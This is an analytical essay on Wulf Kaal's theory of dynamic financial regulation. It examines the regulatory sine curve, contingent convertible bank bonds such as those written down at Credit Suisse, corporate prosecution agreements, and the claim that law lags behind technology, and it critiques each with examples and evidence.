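# Wulf Kaal's theory of dynamic regulation and its roots in financial regulation

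## How Kaal's theory grew out of financial rules written after crises

In Wulf Kaal's theory of dynamic regulation, lawmakers keep fixed legal rules but add mechanisms that supply current information about the regulated firms, so that regulators can adapt before the rules fail. Kaal, a law professor at the University of St. Thomas in Minneapolis, developed the theory in 2013, while US agencies were still implementing the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled financial regulation after the crisis of 2007–2008.

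Kaal studied in Berlin, Liverpool and Illinois and worked for a New York law firm and Goldman Sachs before he began to teach. In his doctoral thesis, *Hedge Fund Regulation by Banking Supervision* (2006), he already argued that one standard kind of fixed rule, requiring hedge funds (lightly regulated investment pools) to register and disclose information, had limited use. He thought regulators could oversee the funds better indirectly, through the Basel II capital rules for the banks that lend to them.

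The thesis drew on new institutional economics, which studies rules as tools that people with limited knowledge build to coordinate. Christian Kirchner, a lawyer and economist at Humboldt University in Berlin and Kaal's co-author on a 2005 paper about European company law, worked in the same school. Kirchner (2011), in *Evolution of Law*, argues that because nobody who drafts a statute can foresee all its effects, a legal rule is a hypothesis about how to solve a problem, and lawmaking proceeds by trial and error. Legislatures correct their mistakes slowly. Private rulemakers, such as accounting bodies or two companies negotiating a contract, know the facts better and can react sooner, but their rules may harm outsiders who never agreed to them. The outsiders appeal to the state, the state responds with binding law, and private parties look for a way around it, with the public rulemaker learning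 something from each round.

Kirchner did not think private rule-making automatically brought better information or more flexibility than legislation. The government-appointed commission that wrote a corporate governance code for German companies gained neither, because it worked much like a legislature. Kaal's theoretical chapter, *Evolution of law* (2014), shares its main title with Kirchner's article and appeared in a volume in Kirchner's honour.

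### The regulatory sine curve

Kaal added a diagnosis of when rulemakers act to Kirchner's account of how they learn. He took it from John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, who uses the term "regulatory sine curve" for oversight that tightens after a crash and loosens as markets recover. Kaal's 2013 essay in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, *Dynamic Regulation of the Financial Services Industry*, traces the curve to a collective action problem. A few large banks each have a lot at stake in a rule, so they pay for lobbyists, while millions of investors each have little at stake and can leave the effort to somebody else. The industry therefore gets most of what it wants in ordinary years. A crash makes the public angry, and ambitious politicians take on the work of organising that anger. As markets recover, public attention fades and the industry regains its influence.

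The timing also makes the rules worse, because Congress legislates in a hurry, with incomplete information, and aims at the crisis that just happened.

The historical evidence for the first half of the curve is good. The legal historian Stuart Banner studied three hundred years of English and American securities law and found that most major new rules came right after crashes. The cycles are irregular, however. In *The Financial Regulatory Cycle*, Cunha (2020) counts only three long ones in the United States since 1776, with smaller cycles inside them.

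### Ten years of section 404

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is Kaal's most detailed example. Congress passed the act in 2002, after the dot-com bust and the Enron scandal. Section 404 required managers of public companies to report every year on their internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, and outside auditors to attest to those reports. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, then issued Auditing Standard No. 2. It required auditors to evaluate how the controls were designed and whether they worked, in addition to auditing the financial statements. Accounting firms profited, but companies objected to the cost, and some foreign issuers left US exchanges, citing section 404 as a leading reason.

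The retreat began in 2007, when the Board replaced the standard with a lighter one, Auditing Standard No. 5, and acknowledged that costs had been greater than expected. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest expansion of US financial regulation since the 1930s, exempted companies with a market value of $75 million or less from the auditor's attestation. In 2012 the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act also exempted "emerging growth companies", defined by annual revenue below $1 billion. Kaal also lists an exemption by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for companies worth less than $125 million, but the document he cites is the report of an advisory committee, which could only recommend such an exemption, not grant it.

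Kaal takes the episode to show that broad rules enacted at a politically convenient moment are often rolled back. This reading fits some of the steps better than others. A working paper by Dechun Wang and Jian Zhou, which Kaal cites, found that audit fees fell under the 2007 standard and found no evidence that audit quality fell with them. If that is right, the Board saw what its first standard cost and fixed it, which is the kind of learning Kirchner describes, though it took three years. The JOBS Act is better evidence for the curve, since Congress justified the exemption by the jobs and stock-market listings it would bring, a reason that has little to do with whether the controls worked. The 2010 step fits the curve poorly because Congress loosened section 404 in the same statute that tightened many other rules, and a single curve cannot show both changes.

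Congress and regulators have also loosened parts of Dodd-Frank, and have reversed some of those changes. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically comes under the act's stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that watches for threats to the whole system. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Presidential Pendulums in Finance* recounts how the council moved away from designating individual nonbank firms for special supervision and toward reviewing risky activities. In 2023 the council made designation easier again. In 2025 Congress cut the funding ceiling of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another Dodd-Frank creation, by nearly half. The journal article on these presidential pendulums argues that presidents who loosen and tighten rules informally, without the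 usual public rulemaking procedure, can make regulatory cycles more frequent.

### What private fund advisers reported

Kaal also collected his own data. Title IV of the Dodd-Frank Act required many advisers of hedge funds and other private funds to register with the SEC and disclose more about their business. The industry had fought registration before. Kaal (2013), in *Hedge Fund Manager Registration Under the Dodd-Frank Act*, describes how the SEC imposed it in 2004, a federal appeals court threw out the rule as arbitrary two years later, and advisers who had registered then promptly deregistered.

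In 2012, after the new registration date, Kaal surveyed advisers and received 94 responses. Three quarters said the requirements had not affected their investors' returns, according to American Banker's *Hedge Fund Managers Taking Dodd-Frank in Stride*. Four fifths had not considered the act when deciding how large their funds should be, and seven in ten planned no strategic response. *Dodd Frank not such drag after all* (2012), a press account of the survey, reports that a majority put their operating costs under the act at $50,000 to $200,000 a year. Kaal used the same 94 responses in *What Drives Dodd-frank Act Compliance Cost for Private Funds?* and found that costs were associated with the number of funds an adviser managed. He found no link between the amount of money under management and the cost per unit, which goes against the common complaint that compliance falls hardest on small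 firms.

A separate survey of 41 other executives also found that hedge funds generally did not regard registration as onerous, Bloomberg Law reported in *Hedge Funds Not Concerned About SEC Registration, Study Finds* (2012).

A few years later, Kaal studied the industry again in *The Private Fund Industry Five Years After the Dodd-Frank Act* (2016). Of the 1,267 registered advisers in the population, 69 responded (5.4%). The main effects he found were uncertainty and higher costs. Yet in *The Post Dodd-Frank Evolution of the Private Fund Industry* (2016), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, he concluded that the industry had absorbed the increased compliance costs relatively quickly.

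About 95 percent of advisers did not respond, so the later figures could be wrong in either direction. Advisers with a grievance have a reason to answer, while those with the heaviest paperwork may not have time. Even taken at face value, the two surveys give little support to Kaal's larger claim that rules written after a crisis are costly and badly fitted. They show a real cost, but one that the industry could bear. They show hardly anything about fit, because the questions covered the advisers' costs, strategies and profits, not whether the SEC learned anything useful from the new filings, which would show whether the rule suited its purpose. The case for bad fit has to rest on examples like section 404.

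### What dynamic regulation adds to fixed rules

Kaal calls the rules that Congress and the agencies ordinarily make "stable and presumptively optimal rules". In *Addressing the Regulatory Sine Curve*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he defines them as rules that, once in place, change only through other rules or Acts of Congress. They are "presumptively optimal" in that the people who make them treat them as the right permanent answer, although the conditions that made them right keep changing. In *Dynamic Regulation to Curtail Excessive Corporate Risk-Taking*, Kaal (2016) later made the stronger claim that faith in such rules in many ways perpetuates excessive risk-taking, and with it the crises and the regulatory cycle.

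The same blog post lists what a mechanism must do to count as dynamic:

- It increases the supply of decentralised information, meaning facts about particular institutions that the institutions themselves or their markets hold and a central regulator does not. How a bank's managers are paid, and how they would probably react to a shock, would both qualify.
- It creates feedback effects, exchanges of information between regulators, firms and markets that show how the rules are working. Had the first year's audit bills under section 404 gone straight to the Board and prompted a revision then, that would have been one.
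- It encourages cooperation between rulemakers, public and private.

Kaal's candidates for dynamic regulation are bank bonds that convert into shares when a trigger is met, and settlements in which companies accept reforms and supervision in return for leniency. Neither replaces a statute, and he calls dynamic regulation a "supplemental optimization process". Regulators are supposed to use the information it produces to judge whether a part of the market needs a new fixed rule. He also wants them to try different mixtures of fixed and dynamic rules in different jurisdictions at the same time.

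The aim is anticipatory regulation, rulemaking that responds to signs of a coming problem and not only to harm already done. Kaal overstates his case when he writes that anticipation plays no significant role in the current framework. The Dodd-Frank Act gave the Oversight Council the job of identifying emerging threats and set up an Office of Financial Research to collect data for it. Kress and Turk (2022), in *Rethinking Countercyclical Financial Regulation*, note that the act and related reforms included several features meant to dampen booms and busts. A more serious problem is that Kaal explains how regulators could draw conclusions from better information but names no official who would have to act on it and sets no deadline. He leaves the procedures for putting the idea into practice outside the essay.

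### A check on the anticipatory curve

Kaal uses curves to show how he wants the timing of regulation to improve. In his account, a financial cycle begins with a shock that creates optimism, such as a new technology. Credit expands, confidence fades, and then banks fail. In his first figure, regulation starts to climb only as conditions worsen and peaks after the failures. In the second, it tracks the financial cycle. In the third, anticipatory figure, regulation follows a sine curve and the financial cycle follows a cosine, so regulation peaks before the failures do.

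Kaal offers these curves as illustrations, not measurements. He says expressly that he does not claim the first two are accurate, and he fits none of the three to data. Still, the third implies specific timing, which can be shown with an example that is not Kaal's. Suppose the cycle lasts 12 years. Let credit be cos(2πt/12) and regulation sin(2πt/12), with *t* in years and both measured as distance above or below their average.

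| Year | Credit | Regulation | State of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | Credit peaks |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | Regulation peaks while credit shrinks |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | Bank failures peak |
| 9 | 0 | −1 | Credit grows fastest, regulation is loosest |
| 12 | +1 | 0 | Credit peaks again |

Regulation leads the failures by three years, but it stays below its average while credit expands, from year 6 to year 12. In year 10 it stands at −0.87 and in year 11 at −0.5. This follows from the choice of curves. The growth rate of credit is −(π/6) sin(2πt/12), which is the regulation curve turned upside down and rescaled, so regulation is weakest when credit grows fastest. To restrain the boom, regulation would have to peak along with credit in year 0, three years earlier than in Kaal's figure. In the text, Kaal describes regulation as increasing when credit becomes easier to get. The curve does begin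 to rise in year 9, but from its lowest point.

The same arithmetic also makes reacting late, the habit Kaal wants to cure, look effective. A regulator whose strictness peaks in year 9, three years after the failures, would be stricter than average throughout the next expansion. This result is a poor basis for policy because real booms can last a long time and end abruptly, unlike the smooth, symmetrical waves of equal length assumed here. The arithmetic shows only that regulation can tighten before a crash and still be too late to restrain the boom that causes it.

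### McDonnell's institutional remedies

The curve does not meet the standard that Brett McDonnell, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, proposed in the same year. McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, argues that regulation should tighten during booms, to hold back borrowing, and ease after a crash so that banks can lend again. In practice it does the reverse. Scholars disagree about whether the hasty rules after a crisis are worse than the loosening in good times. McDonnell reads US history as showing both faults, but thinks the long-run level of regulation comes out roughly right. This makes him wary of simply slowing lawmaking down, because if Congress can pass strong rules only after a crash, an obstacle to hasty rules also hinders needed ones.

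McDonnell's proposals mostly change who makes the decisions and what pressure they face. Courts could examine an agency's reasons closely and strike down the worst rules in either phase. He thinks a federal appeals court did this badly in 2011, when it voided an SEC rule on shareholders' access to corporate ballots. He would protect the independent budget of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (Congress lowered the cap on its funding in 2025) and have the head of the Federal Reserve, not the Treasury secretary, chair the Oversight Council. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano would let crisis laws lapse unless Congress renews them, but McDonnell prefers an independent panel that reviews each law after about five years and proposes amendments or repeal. He also discusses automatic triggers for some rules.

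Another of Kaal's devices is the regulatory contrarian, which McDonnell and Schwarcz had introduced two years earlier in *Regulatory Contrarians* (2011). A contrarian, such as an ombudsman or a research office, is attached to an agency but independent of it, and can advise but not make rules. McDonnell admits that getting agencies to listen is the hard part.

Kaal replied in the law review's online forum with *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles Via Dynamic Regulation* (2013), whose title presents his own mechanism as the way to flatten the cycle. The Wake Forest essay shows how the two differ. McDonnell wants to shield or counterbalance regulators, while Kaal wants them to know more. But Kaal's own explanation of the cycle is political. If lobbying and public indifference loosen the rules in good times, a regulator with an excellent early warning still faces both. One of his footnotes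 quotes two scholars, Jeffrey Gordon and Christopher Muller, who find it "hard to believe that regulators were unaware" of declining standards in subprime mortgage lending before 2007. McDonnell gives an earlier example from the 1990s, when the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed to regulate derivatives and the industry opposed it. Regulation of credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default) had to wait for Dodd-Frank.

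Kaal gets more support from Dan Awrey of Cornell and Kathryn Judge of Columbia. In *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*, they see a fundamental mismatch between a dynamic, complex financial system and the current approaches to regulating it. On this view, ignorance would be a problem even without lobbying. *Eastern Medicine for Western Finance* pursues the same argument, comparing finance to the human body, which doctors also treat without fully understanding how it works. It recommends something like the process behind the US dietary guidelines, in which a varied group of experts regularly reviews the official advice against new research and public comment.

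That matches Kaal's diagnosis, but the remedy is closer to McDonnell's review panels. The remedy also addresses part of what Kaal's essay leaves open, because a panel with a fixed date has to meet and report even during a boom, whether or not anyone in Congress is worried about banks. Whether Congress would then act on the report is as uncertain as whether it would act on Kaal's signals.

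## Convertible bank bonds and corporate settlements as early warnings

Kaal's most developed proposal for getting better information to regulators is the contingent capital security, or CoCo (short for contingent convertible). This is a bank bond that turns into shares, or loses some or all of its value, when the bank hits a stated trigger. It is a contingent rule, meaning a rule or contract term whose effect changes automatically once a stated condition holds. The bank and its investors agree in advance what will happen, whereas under an ordinary capital rule an official has to notice that the bank is short of capital and order it to raise more.

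Large European banks issued the first of these bonds after the financial crisis. In November 2009 Lloyds, a British bank, exchanged older debt for £7.5 billion of bonds that would convert into shares if its main capital ratio fell below 5%. Rabobank of the Netherlands followed in 2010 with notes that would repay only a quarter of their face value after a similar fall. Credit Suisse announced about $6 billion of convertible notes in 2011, with a trigger of 7%. Kaal and Henkel, in *Contingent Capital with Sequential Triggers*, trace the idea to American bankruptcy scholars of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Two of those scholars wanted to replace court-supervised reorganisation with the automatic cancellation of a company's shares when it defaulted.

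*Initial Reflections on the Possible Application of Contingent Capital in Corporate Governance* (Kaal, 2012) describes how Congress showed interest in contingent capital without mandating it. Section 115(c) of the Dodd-Frank Act required the Financial Stability Oversight Council to study a contingent capital requirement for large banks and for other financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision. The study had to cover how much of this capital firms should hold, what standard should determine when it converts, and whether a requirement would make American firms less competitive abroad. Section 165(b) allows but does not oblige the Federal Reserve to impose a requirement. The council reported in 2012 and left the matter to further study and private experiment, so Kaal's mechanism has been tried mainly in Europe.

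### What conversion does to a bank

A hypothetical bank has assets of 100. It owes 90 to depositors and 4 to CoCo holders, and the remaining 6 is shareholders' equity. The CoCos convert if equity falls below 4% of assets. The bank then loses 3 on bad loans.

| | Assets | Deposits | CoCos | Equity | Equity as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 100 | 90 | 4 | 6 | 6.0% |
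| After a loss of 3 | 97 | 90 | 4 | 3 | 3.1% |
| After conversion | 97 | 90 | 0 | 7 | 7.2% |

Conversion more than doubles the equity ratio, and the bank can now lose a further 7, instead of 3, without becoming insolvent. But conversion brings in no new cash. The CoCo holders paid when they bought the bonds, and conversion only cancels what the bank owes them. If depositors ask for 20 back the next morning, the bank still has to find 20. Kaal calls conversion a "capital injection", which is correct only in the accounting sense.

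Some designs convert only part of the debt. In an example from Mark Flannery, a finance professor whose proposals Kaal and Henkel discuss, the trigger is also 4%, measured by the market value of the shares, and only enough debt converts to raise the ratio to 5%. If the market valued this bank's equity at 3, the same as in its accounts, 1.85 of the CoCos would convert and 2.15 would remain to absorb the next loss.

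### Three kinds of trigger

The trigger can be a capital ratio, a share price or a regulator's decision, and Kaal acknowledges problems with the first two. In a footnote to the Wake Forest essay, he concedes that banks may update accounting figures too rarely for a capital-ratio trigger to work in a crisis. Share prices change every minute, but he accepts that market triggers could lead to manipulation and bank runs. Speculators might sell a bank's shares to force a conversion, and depositors might withdraw their money because the price is falling.

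Kaal's 2012 article collects several fixes that scholars have proposed. Darrell Duffie would use an average share price over a period such as the previous 20 days, so that a brief attack on the shares would not trigger conversion. Robert McDonald would require both the bank's own shares and an index of financial companies to fall. John Coffee, from whom Kaal took the regulatory sine curve, prefers to convert the bonds in steps, with a quarter converting when the share price has fallen 25% since the bonds were issued, another quarter after a further 25% decline, and the rest when the decline reaches 75%.

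Letting a regulator decide when the bonds convert avoids relying on slow accounts or a volatile share price. But the regulator's decision is harder for investors to predict, and it gives up what Kaal likes most about automatic triggers, their independence from official discretion. A regulator may also learn something from a conversion triggered by a ratio or a price, whereas it must already know that information to trigger the conversion itself.

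If CoCos convert too early, while the bank can still manage without the extra equity, that equity may be gone by the time the bank needs it. If they convert too late, they may not save the bank. David Skeel, a bankruptcy scholar whom Kaal cites, doubts that they would help at all in a collapse as sudden as those of Bear Stearns and AIG in 2008.

### What regulators would learn

Kaal (2016), in *Dynamic Regulation via Contingent Capital*, argues that CoCos improve the information available to rulemakers, send regulators a signal and discourage managers from taking risks. He writes that a conversion produces in real time information that a centralised system would need months or years to generate.

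That is hard to accept for a capital-ratio trigger, because bank supervisors already collect the ratio. In the example above, the bank reaches the 4% trigger when it has lost about 2.1, more than a third of its equity. A supervisor who reads the accounts can see equity shrinking from 6 to 5 before any bond converts. A share-price trigger could respond to trouble that the accounts do not yet show, but regulators can already look up the share price. They might learn something extra from the market price of the CoCos, since the holders have good reason to worry about conversion in particular. Kaal lists signalling default risk among the aims of CoCos, but he bases his argument on the conversion rather than on the price beforehand.

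Kaal's claim about the signal is more modest and more persuasive. He grants that regulators have other ways to monitor capital, but from a conversion they also learn that the bank's managers could not avoid it, even though they had every reason to. Regulators can then investigate the bank and check whether similar banks have the same problem, although the conversion does not oblige them to do so. This is a feedback effect in his sense, and it could be useful after a single bank gets into trouble. It is less useful as a warning to that bank's own supervisor, who learns of the conversion after much of the equity has gone.

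### Whether managers would take fewer risks

The case for better incentives comes largely from William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Conversion creates new shares, so the existing shareholders own a smaller part of the bank. If the CoCo holders in the example receive shares worth 4 out of total equity of 7, the old shareholders keep 43% of the bank. Dudley argued that shareholders facing this dilution would have demanded better risk management during the boom. Coffee would also give the former bondholders voting preferred shares, as a counterweight to shareholders who like risk. Kaal and Henkel would grant the extra votes only after a second trigger is met.

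Kaal also wanted banks to pay executives partly in CoCos with an early trigger, so that the executives would lose money well before the bank failed. He thought the pay schemes European banks had introduced lacked this feature. The proposal targets decision-makers more directly than a threat to shareholders does. However, executives could protect their pay by presenting the bank's accounts more favourably, as well as by running it more safely. In *Contingent Convertible Bonds and Banker Compensation*, Toshniwal warns of potential conflicts of interest when managers' pay and the design of CoCos interact.

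Kaal himself reports a finding that poses a larger difficulty. Christian Koziol and Jochen Lawrenz modelled banks with CoCos and found that the bonds are clearly beneficial if contracts can fully control how much risk a bank takes. If contracts are incomplete and leave managers some discretion, CoCos "always distort risk taking incentives" and encourage shareholders to favour excessive risk, because they remove some of the threat of bankruptcy that comes with ordinary debt. No contract can specify every loan and trade a bank will make, so the case with incomplete contracts is the realistic one. Kaal's 2016 article mentions the result only in footnotes.

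The incentive gets worse when the bonds are written down instead of converted. Suppose the same bank cancels its CoCos after the loss of 3 and gives the holders nothing. Equity is again 7, but all of it belongs to the old shareholders, who had 6 before the loss. A loss of 2, just short of the trigger, would have left them with 4. These are book values, and share prices would not jump so neatly. But the shareholders still have little reason to fear the trigger and may even gain from crossing it, which is the opposite of what Dudley described.

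### The exchange with Schwarcz

Kaal returned to the subject of risk-taking in 2016, in a reply to Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University. Schwarcz (2015) had proposed a "public governance duty" that would require corporate managers to weigh a risky project's potential cost to the public against its private benefits. Managers who breached the duty could face lawsuits.

Kaal praised the diagnosis but objected that most of the proposals Schwarcz examined assume that lawmakers can tailor a rule optimally to a problem. He thought this assumption might not hold because financial innovation moves so fast. The objection is stronger against a detailed rule about a particular product than against a general duty to consider the public. Courts can apply such a duty to products that nobody had thought of when it was adopted, although managers may find it hard to know in advance what it requires.

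CoCos also leave out much of the harm that worries Schwarcz. If the bank in the example loses 20, its shareholders and CoCo holders together lose 10, and depositors, a deposit insurer or taxpayers bear the other 10. Paying the managers in CoCos would make them care about the first 10 but give them no direct stake in the rest. The discussion of "regulatory misalignment" in Schwarcz's *Misalignment* (2016) covers contingent capital, executive pay and the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account.

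### Credit Suisse in March 2023

The most prominent test of CoCos came with the rescue of Credit Suisse. On 19 March 2023, its rival UBS agreed to buy it in a deal that the Swiss authorities arranged over a weekend. Martino, Nigro and Vos describe in *CoCos in Europe* how the Swiss regulator supported the deal by writing down CoCos worth 17 billion Swiss francs. The CoCo holders lost their entire investment, while Credit Suisse's shareholders, who normally rank behind bondholders, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

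The regulator, FINMA, based the write-down on a clause covering a "viability event", which included extraordinary government support, and on an emergency ordinance that the Swiss government had just issued. Credit Suisse's capital ratio did not trigger it. At the end of 2022 the bank had reported a ratio of 14.1%, twice the 7% at which the first of its CoCos would have been triggered. The authorities made the decision themselves, so the write-down gave them no new information.

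The bonds also gave little warning beforehand. Their prices fell before the rescue, but so did the bank's share price, and clients had already withdrawn more than 100 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022. FINMA was already examining Credit Suisse. By its own later account, it carried out more than 100 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022, and it asked for stronger legal powers after the collapse. The bank was also running out of cash and losing its clients' confidence while its reported capital was adequate. The write-down added to that capital, but the emergency cash had to come from the Swiss National Bank.

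Kaal could fairly answer that he favours a different kind of CoCo, with automatic triggers that work early. Credit Suisse's shares lost more than three quarters of their value between early 2021 and the end of 2022. Under Coffee's schedule, bonds issued at the start of that period would have converted in full before the final run. Shareholders would have suffered for the bank's mistakes sooner, and new owners might have pressed for changes. But a well-publicised conversion might also have frightened depositors into leaving earlier, and the episode does not show which effect would have been stronger.

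The bondholders challenged the write-down in court, and in October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in a partial decision that it was unlawful. The court found that Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements, that no viability event had occurred under the contracts, and that the emergency ordinance was not a sufficient legal basis. It left open how to reverse the write-down, and FINMA and UBS moved to appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. Such bonds were supposed to work without official discretion, but an official's decision has led to years of litigation.

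### Settlements as a source of information

Kaal's other candidates for dynamic regulation are settlements with companies accused of wrongdoing. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors delay prosecution in return for reforms and cooperation. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, but prosecutors do not file charges in court. A corporate integrity agreement (CIA) is a compliance programme within a civil settlement, mainly in US health care. The company pays for the programme, and the government supervises it and can inspect documents and visit sites. A company that breaches a CIA may face fines, prosecution or exclusion from federal health programmes.

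Prosecutors rarely used DPAs before 2003 but had signed almost 300 by 2013. According to *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* (Arlen and Kahan, 2017), besides fining large companies for crimes, federal officials began to require changes in how the companies police themselves, how they are governed and even what business they do.

Kaal thought these terms could also inform general rules. After a company reports misconduct or prosecutors discover it, an investigation brings out facts that only insiders knew. The settlement sets out what went wrong and what the company must change. If several settlements in one industry reveal the same weakness, a regulator can write a rule aimed at it instead of imposing a broad rule on everyone. Kaal suggested extending both kinds of agreement widely across finance.

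For *The Effect of Deferred and Non-Prosecution Agreements on Corporate Governance*, Kaal and Lacine collected all 271 publicly available deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 1993 to 2013. They coded the terms into 215 categories and subcategories, under headings such as business changes, monitoring, cooperation and compliance programmes.

| Type of provision | Share of the 271 agreements |
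|---|---|
| Any relevant governance change | 97.4% |
| Monitoring requirements | 45.8% |
| Changes to the board | 38% |
| More oversight by senior management | 29.9% |
| Changes to the business itself | 29.5% |

The business changes could be as drastic as closing whole units. Over 30% of the agreements that changed the board gave it new reporting duties. Governance provisions became much more common after 2002.

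The study shows that prosecutors were writing rules for individual companies on a large scale. It provides much less evidence about whether the companies changed, because Kaal and Lacine coded only what the agreements required. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether the agreements lead to lasting reform.

They also found that companies had already made reforms on their own before 63.5% of the agreements, and they infer that such early reforms may not be good enough. The sample cannot show this, because it leaves out companies whose reforms persuaded prosecutors to drop the matter, and some companies in the sample might have been indicted if they had done nothing.

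### Information from companies already caught

A more basic problem for Kaal's theory is that settlements contain information only about companies the government has already caught. Regulators learn little from them about firms that hide misconduct well, or about dangerous practices that are legal, as much of the risky mortgage lending before 2007 was. Kaal treats this limit as an advantage because companies that want to avoid closer supervision have a reason to behave. That incentive may deter misconduct, but it does not make the information more representative.

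The information also tends to be old, because investigators have to find the misconduct, establish the facts and negotiate terms before anyone else can read the settlement. A settlement can still be an early warning for the rest of an industry if competitors have only begun to copy the practice, but the regulator has to notice the pattern. Kaal and Lacine expect regulators to realise "belatedly" what the agreements reveal about an industry. Kaal's Wake Forest essay gives no example of a regulator who changed a general rule because of a settlement.

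Kaal's own example of a CIA raises further doubts. In 2009 the drug company Pfizer paid $2.3 billion to settle allegations that it had illegally promoted several medicines. Kaal cites the case to show how severe the consequences can be for a company that breaks the law while under a CIA. But this means some of the misconduct happened while the government was already supervising Pfizer's compliance. Whistleblowers revealed much of it through lawsuits, so the supervision was not the main source of the information. The settlement put Pfizer under a new CIA.

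One company cannot show that these agreements generally fail, and the wider evidence is mixed. Public Citizen, a campaign group, concludes in *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) that deferred and non-prosecution agreements do not prevent companies from offending again, citing large multinationals that have avoided prosecution more than once. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, compares cases settled through such agreements with cases that ended in guilty pleas. She finds that the agreements are associated with less criminal and accounting misconduct that the authorities later punished, but she also finds evidence against the claim that they reform companies. Her measure counts punished misconduct, so it could miss offences that nobody discovered or pursued.

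Recent policy has made the agreements less demanding. In May 2025 the head of the Justice Department's criminal division, Matthew Galeotti, told prosecutors to keep most corporate agreements to three years or less, use outside monitors more sparingly and consider ending some existing agreements early. In a revised policy, the department also promised not to prosecute companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate fully and remedy the wrongdoing, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Prosecutors may learn some facts sooner as a result, but shorter agreements with fewer monitors will produce less of the continuing information that Kaal wanted regulators to use.

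Boeing's case shows how much still depends on the prosecutors. The company signed a DPA in 2021 over statements its employees had made to the aviation regulator about the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed. In 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. A year later they offered it a non-prosecution agreement, and in November 2025 a judge granted their request to dismiss the criminal case.

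## The claim that rules lag behind technology, and venture capital data as a remedy

In 2016 and 2017 Kaal extended his theory from finance to new technology. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2013, he had linked the weakness of stable and presumptively optimal rules, which lawmakers treat as the right permanent answer, to the cycle of crashes and recoveries. His later papers criticise the same kind of rule in almost the same words, but on the grounds that innovation overtakes it.

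A regulator facing new technology may not know which products are coming or who will sell them, whereas a bank regulator knows which banks to watch and lacks only current facts about them. CoCos and settlements cannot identify future products or their sellers, because they concern companies the authorities already supervise or have already caught. Kaal instead used records of what venture capitalists, the investors who buy stakes in young companies, were funding.

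### The steps of the lag argument

Kaal, in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data*, summarises three of his papers for the Oxford law faculty's blog. One of them is *Regulation Tomorrow* (2017), which he wrote with Mark Fenwick of Kyushu University and Erik Vermeulen of Tilburg University. He starts from the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it, and explains it roughly as follows:

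1. Lawmakers base rules on facts, which they gather after a problem has appeared, and they correct their mistakes by trial and error.
2. Making a rule is slow. Agencies have to meet heavier legal and evidentiary demands than they once did, and Congress is often deadlocked. Kaal and his co-authors cite an estimate of about five years for an informal rulemaking, the ordinary procedure of proposal and public comment, at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).
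3. Companies bring out new products faster than that, so a rule may be obsolete before the agency finishes it.
4. As innovation speeds up, more developments occur that no drafter could have foreseen, and a rule meant to be permanent fits fewer of them.

The second step has good support. Wagner, West and colleagues note in *Dynamic Rulemaking* that the EPA took an average of four years just to get from starting work on a toxic air pollutant standard to publishing a proposal.

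The third step is weaker, because a new product does not always make a rule obsolete. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses observes that the ordinary rules still apply to the latest Holden car, and that killing someone with a newly designed device is still murder. Kaal bases the fourth step on "the exponential growth of technology", but he would also have to show that legal problems multiply along with the products.

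### Is the law systematically late?

Kaal claims that formal rulemaking is "almost always too time-consuming" for innovative products. This goes further than saying that law is sometimes late, which few people would dispute. In 1995, for example, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law interpreted the Americans with Disabilities Act as protecting workers whose genes put them at risk of a disease. Later Supreme Court decisions cast doubt on that reading, and Congress did not pass a specific law against genetic discrimination until 2008.

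Testing that claim requires first defining what it means for the law to be on time. Bennett Moses complains that people who accuse the law of failing to "keep up" rarely define this. In a later article, *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she divides the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds. A new activity may need a special law, such as a ban or a subsidy. It may be unclear how an old rule applies. For example, once in vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to bear the child, a rule giving custody to the "mother" became ambiguous. A rule may cover too much or too little. Finally, a rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

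Only some of these problems require a legislature to act quickly. A court can interpret an unclear word when the first dispute arrives, although the people in that dispute bear the burden of the uncertainty and judges may disagree. In nineteenth-century Illinois, one decision treated a railway line as a public thoroughfare, so the railway did not have to fence it to protect its neighbours' animals. A later decision held that a railway line was not a public thoroughfare, and the railway won that case too.

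Examples of lag are also a biased sample. Bennett Moses points out that the electric can opener required no change in the law, and products like that don't attract legal articles. Suppose that 1,000 new products appear and existing rules cope with 980 of them. A scholar who studies only the other 20 will find that the law fell behind every time, though it did so in only 2% of all cases. The problem could still be serious if those 20 were the most important products. But a collection of failures cannot show that the law usually lags without some count of the cases in which old rules worked.

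In a related count, Wagner and colleagues followed 183 rules in four programmes at the EPA, the workplace safety regulator and the communications regulator. They found that the agencies had revised 73% of the rules at least once, with 462 revisions in all. The EPA had changed all 21 of its rules on chemical testing, while the workplace safety regulator had changed 22 of 40. Agencies can make some minor or urgent changes without the usual public comment, which saves time.

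These rules still technically meet Kaal's definition of stable rules, since an agency changes a rule by issuing another one. But the finding undermines his description of rulemakers who write permanent answers. It weakens the lag claim less, because many of the revisions were minor and a count of them does not show whether they came in time. The study also found that the regulated companies prompted many of the changes, so a rule can respond to people with lobbyists and still be out of date for everyone else.

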